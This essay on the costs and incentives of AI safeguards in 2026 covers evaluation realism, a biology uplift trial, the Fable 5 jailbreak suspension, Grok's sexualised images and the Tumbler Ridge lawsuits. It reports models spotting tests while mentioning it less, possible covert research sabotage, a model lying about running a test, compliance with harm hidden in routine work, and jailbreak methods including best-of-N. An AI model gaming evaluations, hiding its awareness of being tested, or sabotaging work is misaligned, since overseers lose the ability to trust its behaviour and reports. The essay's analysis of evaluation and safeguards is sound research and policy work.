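Misalignment tests are improving, however, and 2026 brought clear progress. Many of them use Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the users and software that the tested model deals with. Without guidance, the inventing model often produces suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues fixed much of this by copying in detail the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then gave models ordinary programming tasks in the copy and asked them to tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best got 62% right.

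The same models could still recognise the sabotage tests, partly because few people ask an AI system to help make its own successor less inclined to protect itself. A well-informed model might suspect a test however realistic the surroundings. Souly and colleagues reasonably answer that the model would be just as suspicious if a lab really did assign such a task, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour at work. This holds as long as the tasks in the test match the ones it meets at work.

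The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the sabotage tests, which suggests that it was saying less rather than noticing less. The institute cautions that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody would catch it, and the tests could miss such a model.

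*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses extra computing power to make tests more realistic. At each step, the system drafts several versions of what happens next, has a copy of the tested model identify what makes them look artificial, and keeps the most convincing one. To measure the result, the tested model is shown a test and a real conversation and picks the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of picking the test rose from 10% to 26%. The rate for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 2% to 7%, a larger proportional improvement, but it still picked the real conversation 93% of the time.

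Realism also changed what the tests found. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was announced openly, but in the more realistic versions it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. A lab that relied on the cruder tests would have been wrongly reassured by the refusals. However, the realistic tests strayed further from what they were supposed to examine, and longer, less realistic tests found more bad behaviour with the same computing power. Ahlqvist and colleagues think the longer tests are a more efficient way to find misbehaviour in current models, which rarely seem to game the tests.

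OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to estimate how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. If this works well, it gives misalignment teams something like an attack success rate, measured in failures per million conversations. The paper still calls traditional tests crucial for rare situations, which a simulation of ordinary use is poorly suited to catch. Simulation can count frequent failures, such as a model lying about having run a test, but even ten million simulated conversations may not reveal a model that waits for one good opportunity to misbehave.

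Some misalignment work is therefore easier to measure than the rest. A team working on common, visible misbehaviour can now bring figures to a budget meeting much like those of a safeguards team, but a team working on rare, deliberate misbehaviour mostly can't, and its tests tend to produce judgments instead of numbers. For example, Apollo reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That finding is useful, but it would be hard to express as a dollar figure.

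### Blocked requests and prevented harm

The figures for misuse safeguards are also incomplete, because they count blocked requests rather than harm prevented. Blocking a request prevents no harm if the person was only curious, finds the answer in a textbook or through another company's model, or would have failed in the laboratory anyway. A single missed request could matter more than a million correct blocks. Learning how much harm is at stake requires measuring uplift, which means watching people attempt difficult tasks with and without a model.

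*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI assistance with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

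Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Too few participants succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless and the classifiers unnecessary. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but almost everyone failed, and the groups differed by only one person. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. On the easier task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after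 seeing the results, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though the models may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

Because the classifiers were off, this is also a rough estimate of the most that perfect classifiers could have prevented among similar people on similar tasks. An attack success rate of 4.4% gives no information about that maximum. A lab could lower that rate every quarter while the harm it prevents stays close to zero, or while the harm grows because the model has become more useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial, so some industry money does go into finding out which is happening.

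The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because models improve, people get better at using them, and developers build tools on top of them. In one task, the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that a better model could avoid. Other difficulties were manual, such as keeping samples free of contamination, and a better chatbot may help less with those. The trial also tested only novices, so it can't show what a trained biologist would gain.

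Repeating the study for each new model would be slow. The participants attended about 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The newest Anthropic model they had used was Claude Opus 4.1, and by the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

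## What does a failed safeguard cost a lab?

In the budget rule, L is the company's loss from a failure. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of its size. A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful public model over a jailbreak. Regulators in several countries investigated the chatbot Grok for making sexualised pictures of real people. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits for allegedly not warning the police about a user who went on to kill eight people. So far, these losses have had little to do with how much harm people suffered. The jailbreak had no known victims, yet Anthropic lost its model within three days of launch, while no court has ordered OpenAI to pay anything over the killings.

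### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend software against attack. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on this problem. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

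Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that an attacker could use, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the US or worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

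In its letter, the government did not explain its concern in detail. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak and misuse the models.

Anthropic objected the same day, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026). As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow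 jailbreak, no leading lab could release anything new.

Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak provided almost no uplift. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted the product back on sale. It also reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

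The government's position on 12 June was more reasonable than these results make it sound. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A technique that found minor flaws in one test might have found serious ones in another, and officials could not yet know its limits. That seems a fair reason to pause for a few days, but 18 days is harder to justify once much weaker models had reproduced the result.

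On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends whatever it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the restrictions at the first release.

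Anthropic also announced a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and a programme for outside researchers on HackerOne, a site where companies run bug bounties. It promised the government early access to future models, computing power for research, and staff to work alongside government testers.

Anthropic put no price on any of this, but the monitoring is probably cheap. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays. If each person cost the company $400,000 a year (an invented figure), staffing three desks would cost $6 million a year. The computing power for the government could cost far more.

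The lost revenue is also uncertain. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, argues that two revenue figures from about two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. A rough estimate is possible from the company's prospectus, which implies revenue of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026 and $180 million a day in the third quarter. At those rates, the whole company would have taken in between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion over 19 days. Most of this was not at risk, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. If the suspension cost 5% of sales, a share chosen only for illustration, the loss was between $85 million and $170 million.

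Investors may have worried more about the next order than about this one. Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reports that a contract linked to Anthropic's expected share price fell 3.7%. The same fall in the company's $965 billion valuation would be a loss of $36 billion, hundreds of times the guess above. However, a speculative contract is a poor guide to the value of a company that had not yet listed. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, mainly because it expected regulators to take longer to review a prospectus with such an unusual risk in it.

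Better classifiers might not have prevented the order, because Anthropic was already in a political dispute with the administration. Bove recounts that earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, wrote that each passing day proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). The order came from a different department and rested on a real technical report, so the dispute may have played no part. But if the dispute did contribute, some of the risk was political, and a lab can't reduce that part by training a better classifier.

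### Grok's sexualised images

Chatbots had embarrassed their makers before Grok. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. In 2023, the company limited the length of conversations with Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, after the chatbot threatened people. Grok's pictures also harmed the real people they showed.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has an account on Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photo of someone and ask it to undress them. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, cite one group of researchers who estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images. The pictures showed women, and sometimes minors, in revealing bikinis or underwear or in degrading poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital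 Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, which doesn't rule out that Grok sexualised children in other ways.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, describes a company that had spent very little on prevention. Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. EU law also required X to assess the risks of its service, but its three annual reports never discussed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk.

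Regulators reacted quickly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026), and Britain's data-protection authority had begun an inquiry by 3 February. Authorities in Canada, Brazil, California and France also investigated, and in April Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors. American lawmakers wanted Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores.

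Penalties have come much more slowly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate how the separate Grok app creates images because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

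The clearest financial figure comes from SpaceX, which now owns the chatbot and prepared to go public in 2026. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. The reserve also covers other cases, so only part of it relates to the images. If that part were a tenth, or $53 million, it would have paid about a hundred safety staff $500,000 each for a year, so under the budget rule a larger safety team looks like an easy decision.

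That calculation leaves out revenue. SpaceX sold looser limits as a feature. Grok had modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", and Musk said in March 2026, after the scandal, that Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film. A safeguard that made Grok less permissive might have reduced sales, which would make R in the budget rule negative. Vergnolle believes the guardrails were left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. SpaceX warned investors in its filing, according to excerpts in PC Gamer, that such features could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on selling its products in some countries.

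It is unclear whether users or advertisers left. The estimate of 83.5 million users covers the quarter when the scandal was just beginning, so it can't show a later fall. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* mentions weak adoption of Grok by businesses, but they might have avoided it for other reasons, such as the model's quality.

The company first limited the image tools of Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. In January it said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people and stopped users from making them in places where they were illegal. However, Reuters found that Grok still made such images on request, even when told that the person had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). By October, after talks with Ofcom, the company had also stopped people with British internet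 addresses from making or viewing pornography with the Grok app's image generator.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. On 10 February 2026, she killed two relatives at home and six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself.

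Several layers of the safeguard worked. OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account, people reviewed it, and the company banned her. The ban did not keep her out, but the lawsuits are mainly about the decision not to call the police. According to the complaints summarised in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), a safety team recommended referring the case to the police, but the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI has said the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

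The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI accepted the risk of deaths to protect its brand. If they prove this, it would complicate the view that concern for reputation makes labs invest in misuse safeguards. A company worried about its reputation wants to prevent a massacre, but it may also want to avoid becoming known for reporting its users to the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, denies that the people making these decisions put safety second.

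Seven relatives and victims of the Tumbler Ridge attack sued OpenAI in April, and another 30 plaintiffs, including students and teachers who saw the attack, sued in September. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the school district then also sued. They want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, for which the Canadian and provincial governments have committed $100 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*.

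In November, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits. Its two main arguments are that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech, as it protects books and video games, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, replies that California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

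The judge had not ruled on dismissal by early December, but on 3 December she refused to keep most of the conversations secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the parties may black out only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name. A hearing on 17 December concerns OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia, where the plaintiffs say wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. OpenAI's L for the same failure could therefore vary greatly depending on which court hears the case.

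Proving that OpenAI caused the deaths will be difficult. The company says that none of the more than 10,000 messages from the account mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 the shooter sent only about three a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). American prosecutors have charged a woman in Seattle with conspiring with the shooter. *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* (Charlebois, 2026) reports that the two exchanged nearly 74,000 texts. The woman has pleaded not guilty, and her trial is set for December 2027. A jury would have to decide how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI when at least one person other than the killer may have helped plan the attack. It would also have to guess what the police would have done if warned eight months earlier.

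These suits could discourage labs from looking for dangerous users. The plaintiffs' duty-to-warn argument depends on what OpenAI's reviewers knew, which they learned because the company had paid for monitoring. A lab that never reads its users' conversations can't be blamed for ignoring its reviewers' advice. Delaney and colleagues saw a similar problem in misalignment research, where a lab's own experiments can later serve as evidence of negligence. Ignorance would be only a partial defence, though, because British Columbia also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts, and that claim would remain even if nobody at OpenAI had seen the account.

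OpenAI also faces official pressure in Florida, where the attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT and filed a civil suit. Both now figure in the murder case over a shooting at Florida State University. In December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to AI companies about gun violence. According to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, their requests include human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, referral of serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and continuing audits. The letters have no legal force, but plaintiffs may quote them in later lawsuits against companies that ignore them.

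### Which failure would worry a finance department?

| Case | When the company first felt it | Cost known by early December 2026 | Link between the company and the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 3 days after launch | 19 days without the model, plus repairs | The safeguard failed, but there is no known harm |
| Grok images | Within weeks | Part of a $530M reserve; British and EU investigations unresolved | Direct, because Grok made the images |
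| Tumbler Ridge | 2 months after the shooting, 10 months after the ban | The cost of defending 41 suits; no damages | Disputed |

The government order probably matters most in a budget meeting. It immediately stopped Anthropic from selling the model, even during a court appeal. A company has years to contest a lawsuit. If a lab has a 10% chance of paying $500 million in five years, its expected loss is $50 million, which is worth $31 million today at a 10% annual discount rate. The managers who chose the safeguards may also have left by then.

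In the worst case, a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, or punitive damages in 41 cases, could exceed the $85 million to $170 million guessed for Fable. A government could also leave an order in place for a year, which would be worse than either for a company with one leading model. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often losses this large happen.

The Grok case is the easiest to trace to one company because the chatbot's output was the harm. The pictures appeared in public under the chatbot's name, and any journalist could type a request to see whether the company had fixed the problem. Cyberattacks are harder to trace to a lab, since a victim usually sees the malware and not the conversation that produced it. If the attacker used three companies' models, the victim may never learn which one helped. Labs therefore have a stronger financial reason to stop a chatbot from making shocking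 images than to stop it from helping with a cyberattack, even when the attack would do more damage.

### Better safeguards or more visible ones?

Penalizing a lab for a failed safeguard improves safeguards only if those imposing the penalty can tell a good repair from one that merely looks good. Fable's new classifier shows how hard this can be. If Anthropic is right that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, blocking the technique barely hinders attackers, while programmers get more false positives. The classifier still helped Anthropic a great deal if it helped get the controls lifted. In that case, it reduced the company's expected loss in the budget rule without much reducing the expected harm.

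The rest of the repair is more promising. A team that reads jailbreak reports around the clock may catch a serious attack hours earlier, and government testers with early access may find problems before the public does. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A common scale could keep governments from overreacting to trivial jailbreaks and labs from doing too little about serious ones. But the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks would be scored, so outsiders should have a say in setting the thresholds.

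The fixes to Grok often covered only what the law prohibited, though a fake nude image harms a woman just as much in a country without a relevant law as in Britain. Restricting the tool to paying users reduced the number of people who could abuse it, but paying users could still do everything they could before. A full block on sexualised images of real people would be an improvement if it worked, and the company could not simply announce success because reporters could test the block themselves.

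Liability could push labs towards reporting too many people. A lab might ban 1,000 users a year for violent conversations, two of whom would go on to attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 would protect the lab from the claim that it stayed silent, but the other 998 may get a visit from armed officers because of a short story or a bad week. If the police can't investigate so many reports properly, the two dangerous users may be no easier to stop. Privacy law pushes the other way. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI handled the shooter's personal data, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has gone to court over an order to produce documents. These opposing pressures give a lab some reason to look for a reporting threshold that works.

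The lawsuits may also let outsiders judge the quality of a safeguard, which they mostly can't do in the other two cases. Once the conversations are public, anyone can ask whether a reasonable reviewer would have called the police in June 2025. OpenAI's internal documents, which the plaintiffs are seeking, would show what its reviewers and leaders considered.

A lab may also spend money before anything goes wrong. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff before Fable's launch, when the order was only a possibility. This fits the budget rule, which depends on expected losses rather than past ones. The expansion also shows that misuse work can grow at the expense of other work. Anthropic says only that the extra people came from "various teams", so some of them may have been working on misalignment.

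## Do business customers pay for misuse safeguards?

Businesses pay for a capable model and insist on protection for their own data and systems, but they rarely pay for misuse safeguards as such. Safeguards that protect people other than the customer bring in money mainly by letting a lab sell a model it would otherwise hold back, and they sometimes reduce sales. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch attackers who use its most capable models. Less than three months later, after complaints, it offered some customers an exemption.

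### What a business buys for itself

A bank that gives its staff an AI model would suffer if the model leaked confidential files, insulted a customer, or sent money to a thief because of an instruction hidden in an email. The bank therefore wants to know that the model is protected against these failures.

The bank also benefits if criminals can't use the model to write malware, since banks are obvious targets, but it gets that benefit whether or not it is a customer. If other customers pay for a careful lab's classifiers, the bank is just as safe without contributing. Buying from that lab also doesn't protect the bank from an attacker who uses a careless lab's model. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and companies usually pay too little for public goods.

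Labs' advertising to businesses fits this. Anthropic's sales page *Claude Enterprise* says the product meets the "data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption". CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* quotes advice that buyers should ask about costs, data privacy, whether the model improves with the company's own data, versions for particular industries, and who owns the underlying AI. A buyer would learn very little from the answers about whether the model helps strangers attack someone.

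A business also can't treat the lab's safeguards as its own. The research firm Forrester points out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that Anthropic decides what Fable's guardrails cover and how sensitive they are. A company still needs its own controls for anything it wants to detect or prevent.

Stolen accounts are an exception, because customers and strangers need the same protection from them. If a thief uses an insurer's Claude account to attack a hospital, the insurer may face the bill, an investigation and a leak of its own data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that such thefts are hard to spot because a stolen key produces requests that look ordinary one at a time. Customers therefore have a selfish reason to want monitoring over several days, which also protects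 the hospital.

### Selling a model that would otherwise stay restricted

Misuse safeguards can be worth a lot to a lab even if no customer would pay for them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says Fable's additional safeguards let the company share it more broadly.

Suppose a lab could sell a dangerous model to 50 trusted partners for $2M a year each, or $100M a year. With good classifiers, it could sell the model to everyone and make $1 billion a year. The classifiers' R in the budget rule is then the $900M difference, even if customers find the classifiers a nuisance.

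Safeguards add revenue only if the lab would otherwise have restricted the model. A lab willing to sell the unguarded version to everyone would gain no revenue from classifiers, and would probably lose some when they blocked harmless requests. SpaceX was in roughly that position when it marketed Grok's looser limits as a feature. Sales can therefore explain why a lab pays for safeguards once it has decided not to release a dangerous model without them, but not why it made that decision.

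### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Classifiers have trouble telling a criminal from a security tester who writes attack code to check his employer's network. If a lab blocks both, it loses a paying customer and the tester loses a useful tool. Labs use trusted access to address this problem.

In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* describes as a tightly controlled consortium. OpenAI was widening its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Certain companies and vetted independent researchers already had access to OpenAI's most capable models, and it now invited government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, to apply for versions with fewer guardrails. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that help with cyber defence should not go only to the "biggest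 fanciest companies" with the money to buy it. Her fairness argument is reasonable, and wider access also gives OpenAI more customers.

By October, Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each of which includes versions of Mythos:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
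| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier but must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices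 its staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models.

Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards. The restrictions on biology remain, and nobody may use the models for extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock a service offline. A security firm needs separate permission to use its access for client work.

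In July, Anthropic described the programme as free. The company earns money from the use of its models instead, because applicants need a paid plan, and those on Pro, the cheapest plan, need usage credits to run Mythos. It subsidises that use for some defenders. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a $35M fund of usage credits for open-source developers who fix security flaws. The fund presumably costs Anthropic less than $35M, because the company provides computing power rather than cash.

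Demand for the programme appears strong. By early December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of the number of applicants. Some companies advertise their acceptance. ArmorCode announced its acceptance in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Hypernative, which protects blockchain-based financial systems, told its customers that Anthropic does not give this access broadly (Hypernative, 2026).

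These companies value the ability that the safeguards normally block, and they put up with vetting to get it. Vetting reduces the revenue a lab loses to misuse safeguards, because the lab can keep strict classifiers for everyone else without losing its security customers. But it also turns some customers away. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and some of these organisations would presumably pay well.

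### Thirty days of data

Under the 30-day rule, businesses could not get zero data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule was meant to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Storing the data lets a system detect 300 near-copies from one account, which it could not do if it discarded each request after checking it. That is a good reason to store data, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not argue that detection needed exactly 30 days.

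According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that the retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". When the government ordered the suspension of Fable that month, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* cited the rule as part of the company's defence against jailbreaks and said that it "carries real costs for us with customers".

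Some of those burdens appeared within a day of launch. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable because of the retention rule. Microsoft was also offering Fable to its own cloud customers. Anthropic later explained that a business that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update its agreements with them.

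Those contracts help explain why customers push harder on privacy than on misuse. A company's lawyers have immediate work to do when someone new holds the data. The same duties don't arise when a model becomes easier for strangers to jailbreak, because the data stays where it was.

Like tighter limits on Grok, a retention rule can have a negative R in the budget rule. Suppose it avoids $18M a year in expected losses, as the invented classifier project did, and that customers who want zero retention bring the lab $500M a year in profit. If a rival offers them zero retention and 10% leave, the lab loses $50M a year, so the retention rule isn't worth having. If every lab has the same rule and only 2% stop buying, the lab loses $10M a year, and the rule is worth having if it costs less than $8M a year to run. Anthropic's remark about competitors also suggests that a lab may be able to afford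 a safeguard only if rivals adopt it too.

OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's rule. On 19 August, OpenAI confirmed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible customers could keep zero retention, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to look for risks across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the offer with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

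Competition can't be the only reason Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, though the dates suggest it was one. Eight members of a group that represents large banks had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the retreat to pushback from businesses. OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing or the terms more than the decision to find an alternative.

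Anthropic's most revealing concession was to offer eligible customers zero retention on Fable temporarily, because EFS wasn't ready in September. This let these customers use Fable without the stored data that Anthropic had said effective detection required. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to their internal business applications and says that the classifiers that check individual requests still apply. Organisations with the exemption could also join the Cyber Verification Program without data retention, and joining removed some of the cyber blocks.

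Anthropic can reasonably reply that a large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack. But an attacker could use credentials stolen from the bank, and such thefts were one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping data. Either Anthropic accepted some extra risk to keep these customers, or it concluded that the June rule had covered more of them than necessary.

### Monitoring data that stays with the customer

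EFS entered public beta on 23 November. It is designed to catch attacks that are spread over many requests, without giving Anthropic's staff access to the customer's data.

Suppose a thief steals an insurance company's login details and uses its Claude account to prepare an attack, sending 60 requests over four days. Before the theft, the insurer has already set up storage with its cloud provider and chosen who can access it. It also holds the encryption keys and logs every access.

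Each of the thief's requests first passes through the usual classifiers, which don't flag it, and Claude answers. EFS then writes an encrypted record to the insurer's storage, where it stays for 30 days. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that these records can include the request, the answer and the model's reasoning. The system promptly deletes its temporary copies.

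The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored records. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. By the fourth day, it may connect the 60 requests and open a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not what anyone wrote.

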